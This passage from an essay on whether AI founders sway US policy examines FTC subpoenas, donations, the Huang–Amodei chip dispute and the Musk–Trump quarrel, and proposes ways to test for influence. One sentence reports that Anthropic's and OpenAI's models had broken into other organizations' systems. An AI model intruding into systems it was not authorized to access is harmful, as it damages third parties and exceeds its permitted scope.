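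Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to receive disproportionate government scrutiny. It had fought the Pentagon in court for months, so its executives had reason to suspect retaliation. But the FTC also subpoenaed OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, had with his wife given $25 million to a super PAC that supports Trump. Both companies had disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems, which would give any regulator a reason to ask questions. The companies' donations, lobbying and signatures on the accord evidently did not prevent the investigation, which is still open.

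### Telling influence from agreement

Trump and most large developers wanted light federal regulation before they met to discuss it, so getting it is weak evidence of influence. Comparing policy with public opinion doesn't settle whether founders had influence either. Issue One says roughly 80 percent of Americans want rules on AI safety and data security even if they slow development. But in Gilens and Page's data, policy changes with that much public support happened only about 43 percent of the time. Congress often fails to pass popular laws, including many that don't concern technology founders.

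Disputes among founders are better evidence of whether access matters. Huang and Amodei disagreed about selling chips to China, and Trump sided with Huang, who had better access to him. A single case proves little, but researchers could list every federal decision on which large AI developers took opposite sides, and record each company's donations, meetings and former staff in government before the decision. If access matters, the better-connected side should win more often, even when the officials had earlier leaned the other way.

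A founder's sudden loss of access would be a better test. Musk and Trump fell out publicly in June 2025 and reconciled that fall, for reasons that had little to do with the safety of Tesla's cars or SpaceX's rockets. If Musk's access had been protecting his companies, agencies should have treated them more harshly during the quarrel than before or after it, while treating rival companies about the same throughout. Researchers could compare investigations, permits and new contracts, though some of these take more than a few months to decide.

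The drafts would be the most useful evidence of a founder's influence on the White House accord. They would show influence more clearly if Trump's advisers had rejected a term before the state dinner and accepted it after Zuckerberg proposed it, without learning anything new about AI in between. Copied wording would be weaker evidence, because an official may copy a founder's wording only to save time.
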